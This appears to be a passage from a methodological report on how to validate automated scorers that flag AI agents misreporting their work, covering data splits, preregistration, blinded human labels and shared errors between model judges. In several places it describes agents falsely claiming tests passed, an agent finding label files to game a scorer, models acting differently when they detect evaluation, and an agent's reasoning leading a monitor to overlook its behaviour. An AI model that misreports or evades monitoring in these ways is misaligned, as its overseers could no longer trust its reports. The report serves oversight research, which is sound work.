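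The same study found that judges were, on average, more likely to pass a wrong answer if they had written it themselves, a bias called self-preference. The gap was especially large when judges had no reference answer or used one they had written, and a human-written reference narrowed it.

A judge can also favour a model trained on its outputs. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each write responses to 30,000 prompts, and trained a separate copy of a small "student" model on each set. The three large models then judged the students' responses against each other.

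The preference leakage score measures how much more often a student model wins when its own teacher is the judge than it does on average across the two teachers being compared. For example, if each teacher gives its own student 60% of the wins and the other teacher gives that student 40%, the average is 50% and the score is 20%, because 60 is 20% more than 50. With Mistral 7B as the student, the score was 23.6% for GPT-4o and Gemini, 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, and about zero for GPT-4o and Llama.

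For the GPT-4o and Gemini pair, Li and colleagues also varied how closely the judge was related to the model that wrote the training data:

| Relation between judge and data generator | Preference leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Generator trained on the judge's output | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same family and series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

The judges could rarely recognise their own students' writing better than chance, so telling a judge to ignore related models may not help. Style seems to contribute to the bias, because when another model rewrote the responses to remove their style, the score for GPT and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. The bias was smallest on questions with a definite answer, such as maths, and larger on subjective questions, which many safety judgements resemble more closely.

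The score compares judges only with each other, so it can't show which judge is biased or how many labels are wrong. Both pairs with high scores include Gemini, so Gemini may account for much of the effect. The near-zero score for GPT-4o and Llama could mean that neither favours its student, or that the two rate answers similarly.

Developers often train new models on the output of older ones. If the team's new model was trained on output from the model used as the scorer, the scorer may score it too high, which would make a rival model without that training look worse. A scorer from another company would probably reduce this bias, though models from different families can also make the same mistakes.

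### What synthetic data is good for

Synthetic data is still the most practical way to build a scorer. It is fast to produce, whereas the finance experts in Krumdick and colleagues' study needed about an hour to write and check each question and its answer. It also provides many examples of rare events. If an agent misreports in one run out of 1,000, the team would have to read about 100,000 real transcripts to find 100 cases. Rohlfs and colleagues originally included real conversations in their test pool but stopped, partly because true failures were too rare to affect the results.

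The team can get more reliable labels by planting faults like those in the study of clinical agents. For example, the team can take a real transcript in which all the tests passed, edit the log to show that two failed, and leave the agent's statement "all tests passed" unchanged.

*LLM as a Meta-Judge* (2026) uses a similar idea to test metrics for generated text. A model degrades the meaning of texts by controlled amounts, and the researchers check whether the metrics detect the changes. On question answering, the results correlated above 0.9 with results from human judgements. The researchers needed existing human judgements to measure this correlation, and they say a new task may still require a small set of human labels. They also consider circularity a critical problem when the same model generates the data and judges it.

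Synthetic data can also spare people from reading harmful or private material, though it may help least with the most disturbing cases. The MagicSchool test sets contain no student conversations, but commercial models refused to write realistic failures involving self-harm, abuse and domestic violence, so the staff wrote those themselves with help from another model.

A bad result on synthetic data can be enough to reject a scorer. If the scorer passes a synthetic transcript in which an agent claims success directly below a log full of errors, and someone has checked that the fault is there, the team doesn't need real transcripts to know the scorer isn't ready. Rohlfs and colleagues rejected one version of their student safety scorer because it passed a reply that answered a homework question but ignored the student's statement "I can't take this anymore".

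A good result on synthetic labels supports only a narrow claim. The team can say that its scorer matched the generator's instructions on 96% of 500 held-out synthetic transcripts, and it should name the generator and say that no person checked the labels. It can't describe the 96% as the scorer's accuracy. It also can't quote the scorer's precision on these transcripts as its precision in use, where the prevalence will probably differ. Finally, it can't use error rates from these transcripts to correct the share of the 10,000 real transcripts that the scorer flags, unless it has evidence that the scorer makes the same errors at the same rates on both sets.

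## How are the two sets kept apart in practice?

To learn how well its scorer works on real transcripts, the team needs a confirmation set drawn from the new model's 10,000 runs. It can keep that set separate by working in this order:

1. Write down the claim and the pass mark.
2. Split the data.
3. Restrict access to the confirmation set.
4. Tune the scorer on the development set.
5. Freeze the scorer and the analysis, with a timestamp.
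6. Label the confirmation set.
7. Open the labels once and run the analysis.
8. Report the result, whatever it is.

Freezing comes before labelling because the team can't tune, even by accident, to labels that don't exist yet.

### A claim that can fail

A testable claim would be that, on the new model's transcripts, the frozen scorer flags at least 80% of the runs that raters label as misreporting and at most 5% of the others.

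The team also has to decide in advance how to treat chance. Suppose raters find misreporting in 50 transcripts and the scorer flags 44 of them. Its measured sensitivity is 88%, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of true values reasonably compatible with that result) of about 76% to 95%. The scorer passes if the 80% mark applies to the estimate but fails if it applies to the bottom of the interval. The plan should also cover awkward items, such as transcripts that break off halfway or runs on which the scorer returns no verdict.

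It also helps to list which claims the evidence doesn't yet support. In *Claim-Gated Source-Risk Auditing for Generative Search*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2026) study AI search answers that rely on a source without mentioning that source's interests, such as a product recommendation based on a paid affiliate's review. They built a program that checks structured records of such cases. It handled all 81 possible combinations of judgements correctly and rejected all 192 records that they had deliberately broken. They also list five claims and the evidence each would need. They mark the claim that the program follows its own rules as "completed" and the other four, including that a detector is accurate and that users would benefit, as "not tested".

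### Splitting by more than the item

A random split by item isn't enough when items come in groups. Suppose the team's 1,000 synthetic transcripts came from 20 prompt templates, with 50 transcripts each. A random split would put transcripts from every template in both sets. If one template tends to make the dishonest agent write "everything works as expected", the team may add that phrase to the scorer's prompt. The scorer will then do well on the confirmation set by matching the phrase rather than detecting dishonesty. To avoid this, the team can record each transcript's task, template, generator and date, and assign whole groups to one set or the other.

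Which grouping to use depends on what might go wrong. Splitting by template tests whether the scorer can handle new scenarios, while splitting by generator tests whether it has only learned patterns specific to one model. Splitting by time has the added advantage that transcripts the new model produces after the freeze can't have influenced the tuning.

Kadir (2026), in *RankCert*, separated data in two ways in a simulation study of how to choose between AI tutoring methods. Kadir split the real student data into training, validation and test sets of 3,533, 760 and 707 students, with no student in more than one set. Kadir also made choices using four of five families of simulated students and tested those choices on the fifth, holding out each family in turn. A safety team could similarly tune on transcripts from four generators and test on a fifth.

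*Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* (Bousetouane, 2026) used separate items for the two sets but took them all from one source. It proposes an index of whether an AI agent is ready for release and tests it on 12 configurations, which combine three models with a weak or strong setup (instructions, tools and guardrails) in healthcare or finance. For each configuration, Bousetouane calculated the index from 25 conversation turns with built-in traps. Another 10 turns, with different traps, determined whether the agent passed an "exam".

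Eight configurations failed and four passed. The index had an AUC of 0.98, which means the failing configuration had the lower index in nearly all of the 32 possible failure-pass pairs.

No trap appeared in both packs, so the index wasn't graded on the turns that produced it. But both packs came from the same software and were scored with the same protocol. If the traps are unrealistic or the scorer misses some kind of failure, the problem affects both packs.

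The paper's table also suggests that the exam was easy to predict. The behaviour score from the first pack, one of the index's four parts, was about 52 or lower for every configuration that failed and 96 or higher for every one that passed. That would give this score alone a perfect AUC of 1, although the paper reports 0.80 for it. The exam therefore mostly shows that agents which fall for one batch of this software's traps also fall for the next. It doesn't show whether the index predicts failures with real patients or customers, and 12 configurations would be too few to settle that.

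How strictly the team must separate the two sets depends on what it wants to claim. If it only wants to correct the flagged share of these 10,000 transcripts, a random sample of them is the right confirmation set, even if some of the same tasks appear in the development data, because those are the tasks the scorer has to score. If the team wants to claim that the scorer will also work on next month's tasks, the confirmation set needs tasks that nobody saw during tuning.

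### From tuning to the sealed result

Someone outside the tuning work should draw the confirmation transcripts, hold them and keep a record of who has seen them. Putting the transcripts in a separate folder offers little protection if everyone who tunes the scorer can open it.

AI agents that help with tuning need the same restriction. In its July 2026 guidance, *Best Practice*, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government institutes from nine countries and the EU, warns that models under test may find solution files left in their environment. An agent told to raise a scorer's accuracy could find a file of labels in the same way.

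The team should also test the raters' instructions on the development set during tuning, because a rubric that people can't apply is harder to fix later. Kadir used pilot runs only to check that the code worked and to time it, and did not report any pilot results as findings.

The freeze has to cover the model behind the scorer as well as the rubric, threshold and analysis. The Network notes that different providers can serve the same model with materially different capabilities, and that a model's output can vary even at temperature zero, the setting meant to make it repeatable. The team should record the model version, provider and settings. It should also run the scorer on the confirmation transcripts straight after the freeze and store the verdicts unread. Otherwise someone could rerun the scorer later and keep the better run.

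The team can show that its frozen files haven't changed since a given date by computing a hash of them, a short string that changes if any character in the files changes, and posting it in a public registry or sending it to an outsider. A date on the team's own computer proves little, since anyone can change it. Zhou and colleagues use hashes for their records, and note that a hash can reveal a change but can't show that the contents were right. Kadir fixed the thresholds, random seeds and comparison methods in a time-stamped specification. A permanent file then linked the code version, inputs, exclusions and results.

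Zhou and colleagues call for at least two trained, blinded raters to label the transcripts. The raters may answer that the evidence is inconclusive. The plan also avoids splitting related websites or query templates across the two sets, excludes synthetic examples from the human-labelled test set, and freezes the rating rules, software and thresholds before anyone opens the labels.

This procedure covers nearly everything a confirmation stage needs, but Zhou and colleagues haven't carried it out. Their paper is useful as a checklist, though it gives other teams no evidence of what resources the procedure requires or whether raters would agree on such subtle judgements.

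### Opening the labels, and what to do after a failure

The team opens the labels by running an analysis script that it has already tested on development data. If the script still has a bug, the team should fix it and publish the results from before and after the fix.

Researchers should also publish disappointing results. Kadir tested five predictions, and the data supported four. The data did not support the fifth, that the new method would make smaller errors than a simple confidence rule when both made a choice about equally often. Kadir reports this in the abstract.

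If the team's scorer flags only 33 of the 50 misreporting transcripts (66%), it misses its 80% target, but the labels are still useful. They give a fair estimate of the frozen scorer's sensitivity, which the team can publish and use to correct the flagged share of the 10,000 transcripts.

If the team then reads the 17 misses and rewrites the prompt, the opened set becomes development data, and the new scorer needs a new claim and new confirmation data. The same rule applies if the team changes the claim instead of the scorer. For example, the team might notice that the scorer did well on coding tasks and badly on everything else. These labels can't confirm the claim "The scorer works on coding tasks", because the team got the idea from them.

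Fresh data doesn't help if the team leaves earlier failures out of its report. If an inadequate scorer has a 15% chance of passing any one test by luck, and the team makes five attempts, the chance of at least one pass is about 56%. The final report should therefore include the number of confirmation attempts.

### What official guidance recommends

The Network calls it one of the most common and consequential mistakes in capability elicitation to tune on the same data used for the final result. Capability elicitation means adjusting prompts, settings and tools to bring out what a model can do. Where possible, the Network wants three sets with no items in common:

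| Set | Use | Suggested size |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory | Trying things by hand and reading the model's responses | A few items, such as 2 to 5 |
| Tuning | Improving prompts and settings | 70–80% of items |
| Evaluation | The final reported result only | 20–30% of items |

In this report's terms, the first two sets are development data and the third is the confirmation set. According to a footnote, the percentages are a rule of thumb, and the absolute size of the sets usually matters more.

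The percentages would not work well for the misreporting study. If the team could afford 200 human labels, the evaluation set would contain 40 to 60 transcripts, and at a prevalence of 4% only about two would involve misreporting. The team can use synthetic transcripts for much of the development work, so it would do better to use most of its human labels for confirmation.

The Network's glossary also calls preregistration best practice. In its version, evaluators write, review and approve both the experiments and draft reports of the results before they start setting up the model they will test. Writing the report with gaps for the numbers is a good way to check a plan, because the team has to decide what it would say if the scorer failed.

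Applying this guidance to safety scoring extends it beyond its scope. The document mainly covers automated tests of what models can do. It excludes propensity evaluations, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, and tests of safeguards and agents. The misreporting study measures an agent's propensity, so two of these exclusions apply to it. The Network's split is also mainly for tuning the model under test, whereas the team is tuning a scorer.

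The statistical reason for the split is the same for prompts and scorers, but overfitting has different consequences in each case. For more detail on the split, the Network refers readers to *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, a post by the UK's AI Security Institute. The institute explains there that a key priority is not to underestimate dangerous capabilities. If its researchers fit a prompt too closely to their test items, the model will look more capable than it is, which at least errs on the side of caution. An overfitted scorer, by contrast, makes a team too confident that it would catch unsafe behaviour. The institute doesn't suggest proportions for the split in the post, but it asks for a baseline, a pilot study and care to avoid data leakage. Its researchers also share both negative and positive results with one another.

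The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its own draft guidance, AI 800-2, in January 2026. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft covers agents as well as language models and has a section on analysing and reporting results, whereas the Network's guidance leaves out the interpretation of results. Like the Network's guidance, the draft focuses on capabilities, but it says that many of its practices also apply to other kinds of behaviour, such as robustness, which gives slightly more support for using them in safety work. Public comments closed at the end of March. In July the Network's guidance still cited the draft rather than a final version.

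### Asking the same set more than once

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) describe a way to reuse a confirmation set in *The Reusable Holdout*. A program called Thresholdout holds the hidden data, and the team sees only its answers. Each time the team asks how accurate a scorer is, the program does the following:

1. It computes the scorer's accuracy on the development set and on the hidden set.
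2. It compares the gap between them with a threshold, such as 4 percentage points, to which it adds some random noise.
3. If the gap is smaller, it returns the development accuracy.
4. If the gap is larger, it returns the hidden accuracy with random noise added, and subtracts one from a fixed budget.
5. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

For example, if a scorer gets 88% on the development set and 86% on the hidden set, the program will probably return 88%. The team learns that it hasn't overfitted much, and almost nothing else about the hidden data. If the figures are 95% and 85%, the program might return 84%, which alerts the team to overfitting and uses up one unit of the budget.

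Dwork and colleagues tested Thresholdout on randomly labeled data, with 10,000 items in each set, so no classifier's true accuracy could exceed 50%. When they reused the hidden set in the ordinary way to select features, the classifier appeared to be over 60% accurate on it. With Thresholdout, the reported accuracy stayed close to 50%.

The method works poorly on small sets. It relies on differential privacy, a technique that adds enough noise to hide the effect of any single record. In a set of n items, changing one item can move the accuracy by 1/n, so smaller sets need more noise. If B is the budget and σ is the typical size of the noise in the returned accuracy, the average bias from reuse is at most about

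2B / (σn).

Suppose the team wants to keep this bias below 5 points with a budget of one. With 10,000 items, σ only has to be 0.004, or 0.4 percentage points. With 200 items, σ has to be 0.2, so the reported accuracy would typically be off by 20 points, which makes it useless. This is a worst-case guarantee, and the real bias would often be much smaller, but a team with 200 labels can't rely on the guarantee.

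The two sets also have to come from the same source. If the development set is synthetic and the hidden set is real, the gap may exceed the threshold for nearly every scorer, and the budget will soon run out.

### Leaving the data with someone else

A team can also hand its confirmation data to an outside body. NIST (2026) launched such a programme, AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), in July. Organisations submit unreleased datasets with a task, developers submit models, and NIST runs the tests and publishes the scores with measures of uncertainty. Developers never get the test data, so they can't train on it or tune to individual items.

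NIST's AITE programme started with three tests and results from one model. According to *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, all three involve image analysis, in quantum science, genomics and public safety, so the programme doesn't yet check safety scorers. NIST also warns in its *FAQs* that, with so few datasets, people shouldn't expect similar performance on new data and tasks.

The same arrangement could work for scorers, with several companies submitting them to a body that holds human-labelled transcripts. But the holder would have to limit how often it reports scores, because repeated scores leak information, as they did in the ARC Prize contest. Many scorers also run on commercial models, so the holder would need its own copy of the model or have to send the hidden transcripts to the company that runs it. An outside holder also can't make up for bad labels.

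### When a locked set goes out of date

Models change quickly, and critics of locked test sets object that the data can be out of date by the time anyone uses it. Suppose a team locks away 300 transcripts in January, and in June it gets a new model that hides its failures more subtly. A scorer could pass a test on the January transcripts and still miss most of the new model's failures.

This is a good argument against keeping one test set for years, but a confirmation set only has to stay locked from when the team draws it until they open it, which may be a few weeks. For each new model, the team can freeze the scorer, draw fresh transcripts, have people label them and open the labels once. The team then adds the opened set to the development data, where it provides the real examples of misreporting that synthetic data lacks.

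This requires a new round of human labels for every model. A team that can't collect them should name the model and the month in its claim, for example "88% sensitivity on transcripts from the January model", and not imply that the figure still holds in June.

The scorer can also go out of date. If a company withdraws the model version that the scorer runs on, the team can no longer run the frozen scorer, and the replacement needs its own test. To compare the January and June models, the team should run the replacement on both sets of transcripts, because the Network advises using the same rubrics and graders for all the outputs in a comparison. The team also needs human labels for transcripts from both models, since the replacement may be more lenient towards one of them.

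## What makes a labelling process materially independent?

The team has frozen its scorer and locked away a confirmation set of real transcripts, which now need reference labels. If the labeller tends to make mistakes on the same transcripts as the scorer, the labels can't confirm that the scorer works.

The earlier definition of material independence, no important common cause of error, is a working definition that doesn't come from a standard. A common cause is important if it is large enough to change the conclusion. The definition allows for smaller ones because some overlap is unavoidable. For example, a transcript that breaks off before the tests finish may mislead both a person and a model.

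Suppose the transcripts contain 50 cases of misreporting and the scorer catches 40, so its true sensitivity is 80%. The raters also miss ten cases. If their misses are unrelated to the scorer's, the scorer will have caught about eight of those ten. The raters then label 40 cases as misreporting, of which the scorer flagged about 32, so its measured sensitivity is still about 80%. If the raters instead miss the same ten cases as the scorer, they are just as accurate, but the scorer will have flagged all 40 of the cases they label, and its measured sensitivity will be 100%.

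The team can't measure this overlap without knowing the truth, so it has to look for likely causes. Five questions cover most of them:

- Who or what makes the judgement?
- What can they see while judging?
- Who wrote the rubric?
- Who chose the items?
- Who gains from the result?

Other fields have rules for this. Medical researchers compare new diagnostic tests with a reference standard, such as a biopsy, and two documents cover most of these questions. *STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues) lists what a diagnostic study should report. *QUADAS-2* (Whiting, Rutjes and colleagues, 2011) is a tool for judging how biased such a study might be. In engineering, IEEE 1012, a standard for checking systems, software and hardware, divides independence into technical, managerial and financial kinds.

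### Different models can share mistakes

The system under test and its scorer are often versions of the same model. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* describes safety evaluations in which the company's own models grade Claude's responses, with human review as an additional check. If both models fail to recognise the same kind of mistake, only the human review can catch it.

Labelling with a model from another company removes some shared causes of error, including the bias that *Preference Leakage* found in judges towards models trained on their output. But companies train their models on much of the same public text, and the models make many of the same mistakes.

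*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models on two public leaderboards and a résumé-screening task. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models picking wrong answers at random would match 33% of the time. Models with the same provider or architecture shared more errors. However, the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they shared neither, which is a problem for a team that uses the two best models it can find as scorer and labeller.

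*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) adjusts its measure of similarity for accuracy, since two good models will often agree simply because both are usually right. In the earlier example, two 90% accurate sources with independent errors agreed on 82% of items. If two 90% accurate judges instead agree on 94%, their agreement is 12 points higher out of a possible 18, which gives a similarity of 0.67. The paper's measure also uses the probabilities that models give to each answer. Goel and colleagues found that judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves, and that more capable models made more similar mistakes.

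Both studies relied largely on exam-style questions and older models, so their exact figures may not apply to current models reading long agent transcripts. But if the trend has continued, newer models will have more mistakes in common.

Voting doesn't remove a mistake that all the voters make. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) had a jury of three OpenAI models judge other models' analyses of possible security flaws in code. One analysis claimed that null characters inside a string would make a program reserve too little memory. This was wrong, because the functions that measure and copy the string all stop at the same null character. The jury unanimously accepted the analysis, but two human experts rejected it.

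The researchers also tried a jury with one model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. It distinguished correct analyses from the rest with 71% accuracy for one model's analyses and 82% for another's, compared with 66% and 74% for the all-OpenAI jury. When it also had to separate partly correct analyses from incorrect ones, it still did no better than a jury that called every analysis correct. The Google model returned usable votes on less than a third of the cases, so the jury mostly consisted of the other two models. Mixing models from different companies probably helps, but a mixed jury still needs checking.

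A model might also judge differently, or do worse work, when it can tell that a task is part of a safety evaluation. A team that uses a model as a scorer or labeller can check for this by having it label some transcripts twice, once with the safety purpose stated and once with a neutral description, and comparing the labels.

### Human labels that depend on a model

A person's name on a label doesn't show that the person made the judgement. *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West, 2023) used keystrokes and a text classifier to estimate that 33% to 46% of workers paid to summarise medical abstracts on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, had used a language model. A later study, *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, estimated the rate at about 30%. It fell by roughly half when the researchers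 asked workers not to use models and made it harder to do so, for example by disabling copy and paste.

Those figures are out of date, and they come from a writing task. Clicking "misreported" takes less effort than writing a summary, but reading a 50-page transcript takes much more, so raters have a strong reason to ask a model for help. A team can forbid this in the raters' contract and have raters work on computers without access to chatbots. It can also include some transcripts that popular models are known to misjudge. Raters who repeatedly make the same mistakes as those models may be using them.

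Sometimes the team itself gives annotators a model's answer to save time. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment on this practice, with 410 annotators and over 7,000 annotations on subjective tasks. Some annotators saw labels suggested by a model and others worked without them. The suggestions didn't make annotators faster, but did make them more confident. Annotators also adopted the suggestions often enough to change the overall distribution of labels. Models scored significantly higher when evaluated against the assisted labels.

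Anchoring on a scorer's verdicts can greatly inflate the scorer's measured accuracy. Suppose a scorer is right on 90% of transcripts, and raters working alone would label all of them correctly. If the raters see the scorer's verdicts and accept half of its mistakes, the scorer will appear to be 95% accurate. Labels that a reviewer has only approved are therefore less independent than labels a rater produces without seeing the verdicts.

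### Blinding

In diagnostic research, "review bias" can arise when someone interprets one test while knowing the result of the other. For example, a pathologist who knows that a scan looked cancerous may look harder for cancer in the biopsy. *STARD 2015* includes an item for reporting whether the people assessing each test had the results of the other, and *QUADAS-2* includes questions about whether they interpreted each test without that knowledge. Safety evaluators can guard against this bias by freezing the scorer before labelling, so that the labels can't influence it, and by hiding its scores from the raters.

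Raters may infer the scorer's verdict even when the verdict column is hidden, whether from a file name such as "flagged_017", from passages the scorer highlighted, or from a batch in which every transcript is suspicious. The team should remove these clues and mix flagged and unflagged transcripts in random order. It should also hide which model produced each transcript where possible, so that raters who want the new model to look honest can't favour it. After labelling, the team can ask the raters to guess the scorer's verdicts. If their guesses match the verdicts far more often than their own labels do, something revealed the verdicts to them.

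Incorporation bias is a related problem in which the test under study forms part of the reference standard. *QUADAS*, the 2003 predecessor of *QUADAS-2*, included a question about it. A safety team can introduce this bias by letting the scorer under evaluation break ties between raters. If two raters disagree on 20 of 200 transcripts and the team adopts the scorer's label for those, the scorer matches the reference on all 20. If it was right on only ten of them, its measured accuracy is inflated by 5 percentage points.

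Raters and scorers can also be misled by something they both see. *Confidently Incorrect* (Klain, 2026) describes an Anthropic incident report in which an automated reviewer went through more than 140,000 transcripts and missed the behaviour it was meant to detect. Claude's written reasoning had led the reviewer to treat the environment as simulated. The reviewer flagged about 1% of Claude's actions when that reasoning was included, and about 50% when it saw only the tool calls and their results.

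A human rater who reads the same agent reasoning as the reviewer might also be persuaded by it, and would then agree with the reviewer. But the reasoning can also be useful evidence, because it may reveal that the agent knew its report was false. Raters can first label a transcript from the actions and results alone, then read the reasoning and record a second label. The team can then count how many labels changed to see how much its result depends on the agent's account of itself.

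### Shared rubrics and selected items

Suppose the team's rubric defines misreporting as a false statement in the agent's final message, and an agent skips a failing test and never mentions it. A user would probably feel misled, but the scorer and a careful, blinded rater both pass the transcript because they follow the same rubric.

Giving the raters a completely different rubric wouldn't solve this, because their disagreements with the scorer might then come from the definitions rather than the scorer's mistakes. Under IEEE 1012, technical independence requires checkers who weren't involved in development and who form their own understanding of the problem. To apply this, the team could ask someone outside the project who hasn't read the rubric to label 30 development transcripts by answering one question: "Would a user be misled about what the agent did?" If the answers reveal a gap in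 the rubric, the team can fix it before the freeze. The raters don't need the hints in the scorer's prompt, such as phrases that often signal dishonesty, since these could lead them to overlook the same cases the scorer misses.

The choice of items can undermine good labels too. *QUADAS-2* assesses whether a study enrolled a consecutive or random sample of patients, whether it avoided inappropriate exclusions, and whether every patient received the reference standard. If only patients with a positive scan get a biopsy, the study cannot measure how many cancers the scan missed.

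The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a review with a similar structure. Claude Sonnet 5 screened the human turns from the affected period for harmful biological content and flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Staff read the remaining 62 and 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

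Reading only flagged transcripts, as in the review of MagicSchool's flags, can't show what the model missed. People also have to label a random sample of the transcripts it didn't flag.

### Who gains from the result

Many transcripts are borderline, and a rater who wants the model to ship may label more of them honest. Blinding raters to the scorer's verdict limits this bias but doesn't remove it, because raters who work for the company still know which result would please it.

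IEEE 1012 addresses such pressure through managerial and financial independence. Managerial independence means that an organisation separate from the developers decides what to check and how, and can report its findings without restriction or pressure from them. Financial independence means that the developers don't control the budget, so they can't stop an unwelcome check by cutting its funding. In the misreporting study, a manager outside the scorer project could hire the raters, pay them the same whatever labels they give, and receive the labels before the scorer's developers do.

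AI companies have recently begun to let outside evaluators work inside them, which raises the same questions on a larger scale. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks that evaluators have full editorial control. It also says AI companies shouldn't own or govern the evaluating organisations, have other significant business with them, or make payment depend on the findings.

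Practice varies among AI companies. Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started to give a team from METR, a nonprofit evaluator, access similar to an employee's, and that METR would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic can still require METR to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). There may be good security reasons for this, but readers can't judge the redacted evidence. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed this but argued that it fell short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged.

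How funding affects independence is harder to settle. Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture to evaluate it, but Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that the company thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that no standards exist yet for what embedded evaluators should be able to see or how they should report it.

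Formal rules may also miss less obvious incentives. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) criticises the Forum's detailed standard, AEF-1, because its employment check doesn't cover recent jobs or pending job offers. Bak-Coleman also points out that evaluators who want to be invited back have a reason to be lenient, and that disclosure forms can't remove this incentive.

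Using an outside organisation doesn't by itself make the labels independent. If the organisation uses the company's rubric and labels with a model closely related to the scorer, its labels will probably repeat the scorer's mistakes. A blinded employee reading a random sample could give the team better evidence about the scorer, though the public would have less reason to trust that evidence.

### Three cases from 2026

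The table applies the five questions to three recent studies, with mixed results. In *AgentPolicyForge*, Shang, Du and colleagues (2026) built a test for guards, which are models that block an agent from making tool calls that break a company's rules. Li and colleagues tested the jury described above. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) had Claude assess its own conversations for misuse and compared the results with a stronger classifier's. "Open" means that the question can't be answered from the study's headline figures.

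| | Shang and colleagues | Li and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who or what judges** | Partial: a model proposes labels, then a rule checker and a person check them | Strong: people judge | Weak: another model judges |
| **What they see** | Weak: the person sees the proposed label | Strong: the labeller doesn't see the jury's verdict | Open |
| **Who wrote the rubric** | Partial: the researchers, who used the same templates for training and testing | Partial: the researchers | Weak: one company defines misuse |
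| **Who chose the items** | Weak: the researchers dropped cases that failed review | Weak: the jury's verdicts influenced the selection | Open |
| **Who gains** | Weak: the guard's developers ran the test | Partial: a team member labelled, and an outside expert checked some | Weak: the company tested its own method |

Shang and colleagues' test has 1,374 episodes, each with one or more tool calls. Claude Sonnet 5 proposed the labels, a program checked each episode against the coded rules, and one person reviewed each proposed label. The program is useful because it doesn't process text the way a language model does, so its mistakes are likely to have different causes. On the separate training data, its results differed from Sonnet 5's on 191 of the 3,036 records it could evaluate. In 180 of those, the program found a violation where Sonnet 5 found none.

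The weakest step is that the researchers discarded an episode when the person rejected its label, instead of correcting the label. This removed the cases Sonnet 5 had mislabelled. The guard had learned from Sonnet 5's labels, so it may well have failed on those cases too. Human review and balancing the two classes together removed 143 of the 1,517 episodes that had passed the program's checks, so the bias from discarding mislabelled episodes is limited. It could still matter, because the guard misses only 8% of attacks.

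In a follow-up, a reviewer labelled 100 of the final episodes without seeing the existing labels and agreed with 98 of them. This is good evidence that anchoring didn't produce many wrong labels. It doesn't measure the effect of discarding episodes, because the sample came from those that remained. Shang and colleagues say that their checks don't establish independence from Sonnet 5. Relabelling the rejected episodes and keeping them in the test would have removed much of the doubt.

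Li and colleagues did better on blinding. A team member familiar with security analysis labelled the responses without seeing the jury's predictions. That person could still have known that the paper's argument would benefit if the jury failed, so a second expert relabelled one model's responses from the same material the jury had seen. The two labellers agreed moderately, with a kappa of 0.56, while the jury's kappa with each of them was about 0.15.

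The second expert and the jury saw the same reference answers, so a wrong reference answer could have led them to the same mistake. Shared mistakes would have made the jury look better, but it still did badly. Such errors weaken a claim that a scorer works much more than a claim that it fails.

The selection of cases limits the result more. The researchers deliberately overrepresented cases the jury got wrong, so the jury's 42% accuracy on one model's responses doesn't estimate its accuracy on ordinary ones, and blinded labels can't correct for that.

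Zhang and colleagues' method asks Claude for a short safety assessment after each of its responses. On Claude Fable 5, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. This is a reasonable test of whether the method can stand in for a classifier that costs more to run. But it measures agreement between two automated systems, not how much misuse either one catches. If a user tricks Claude into treating an attack as a harmless exercise, Claude may make the same mistake when it assesses the conversation, and a related classifier could make it too.

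Suppose the classifier flags 100 conversations out of 100,000, and the 1% is a share of the conversations it didn't flag. Self-assessment would flag 78 of the 100 and about 999 others. Those others would all count as false alarms, but some might be real misuse, since Zhang and colleagues report that self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods missed. To find out, Anthropic would need blinded labels from a process unrelated to both systems, for a sample of those 999 conversations and a sample of the conversations neither system flagged.

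## When must people do the labelling?

Human labels are slow and expensive, and whether the team needs them depends on what it would take to settle its claim. A program can check whether a test failed. People must judge whether a summary would mislead a user, at least until someone has shown that a model judges such summaries as well as they do. Other claims, such as that the agent meant to deceive, may be impossible to settle from the transcript alone.

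### Claims a program can check

Suppose the agent ends each of 10,000 runs by recording in a field whether all the tests passed. A script can compare that field with the test log, so nobody has to label the runs. People don't need to label planted faults either, such as a log that the team edited to show two failures, as long as someone checks that the fault is there.

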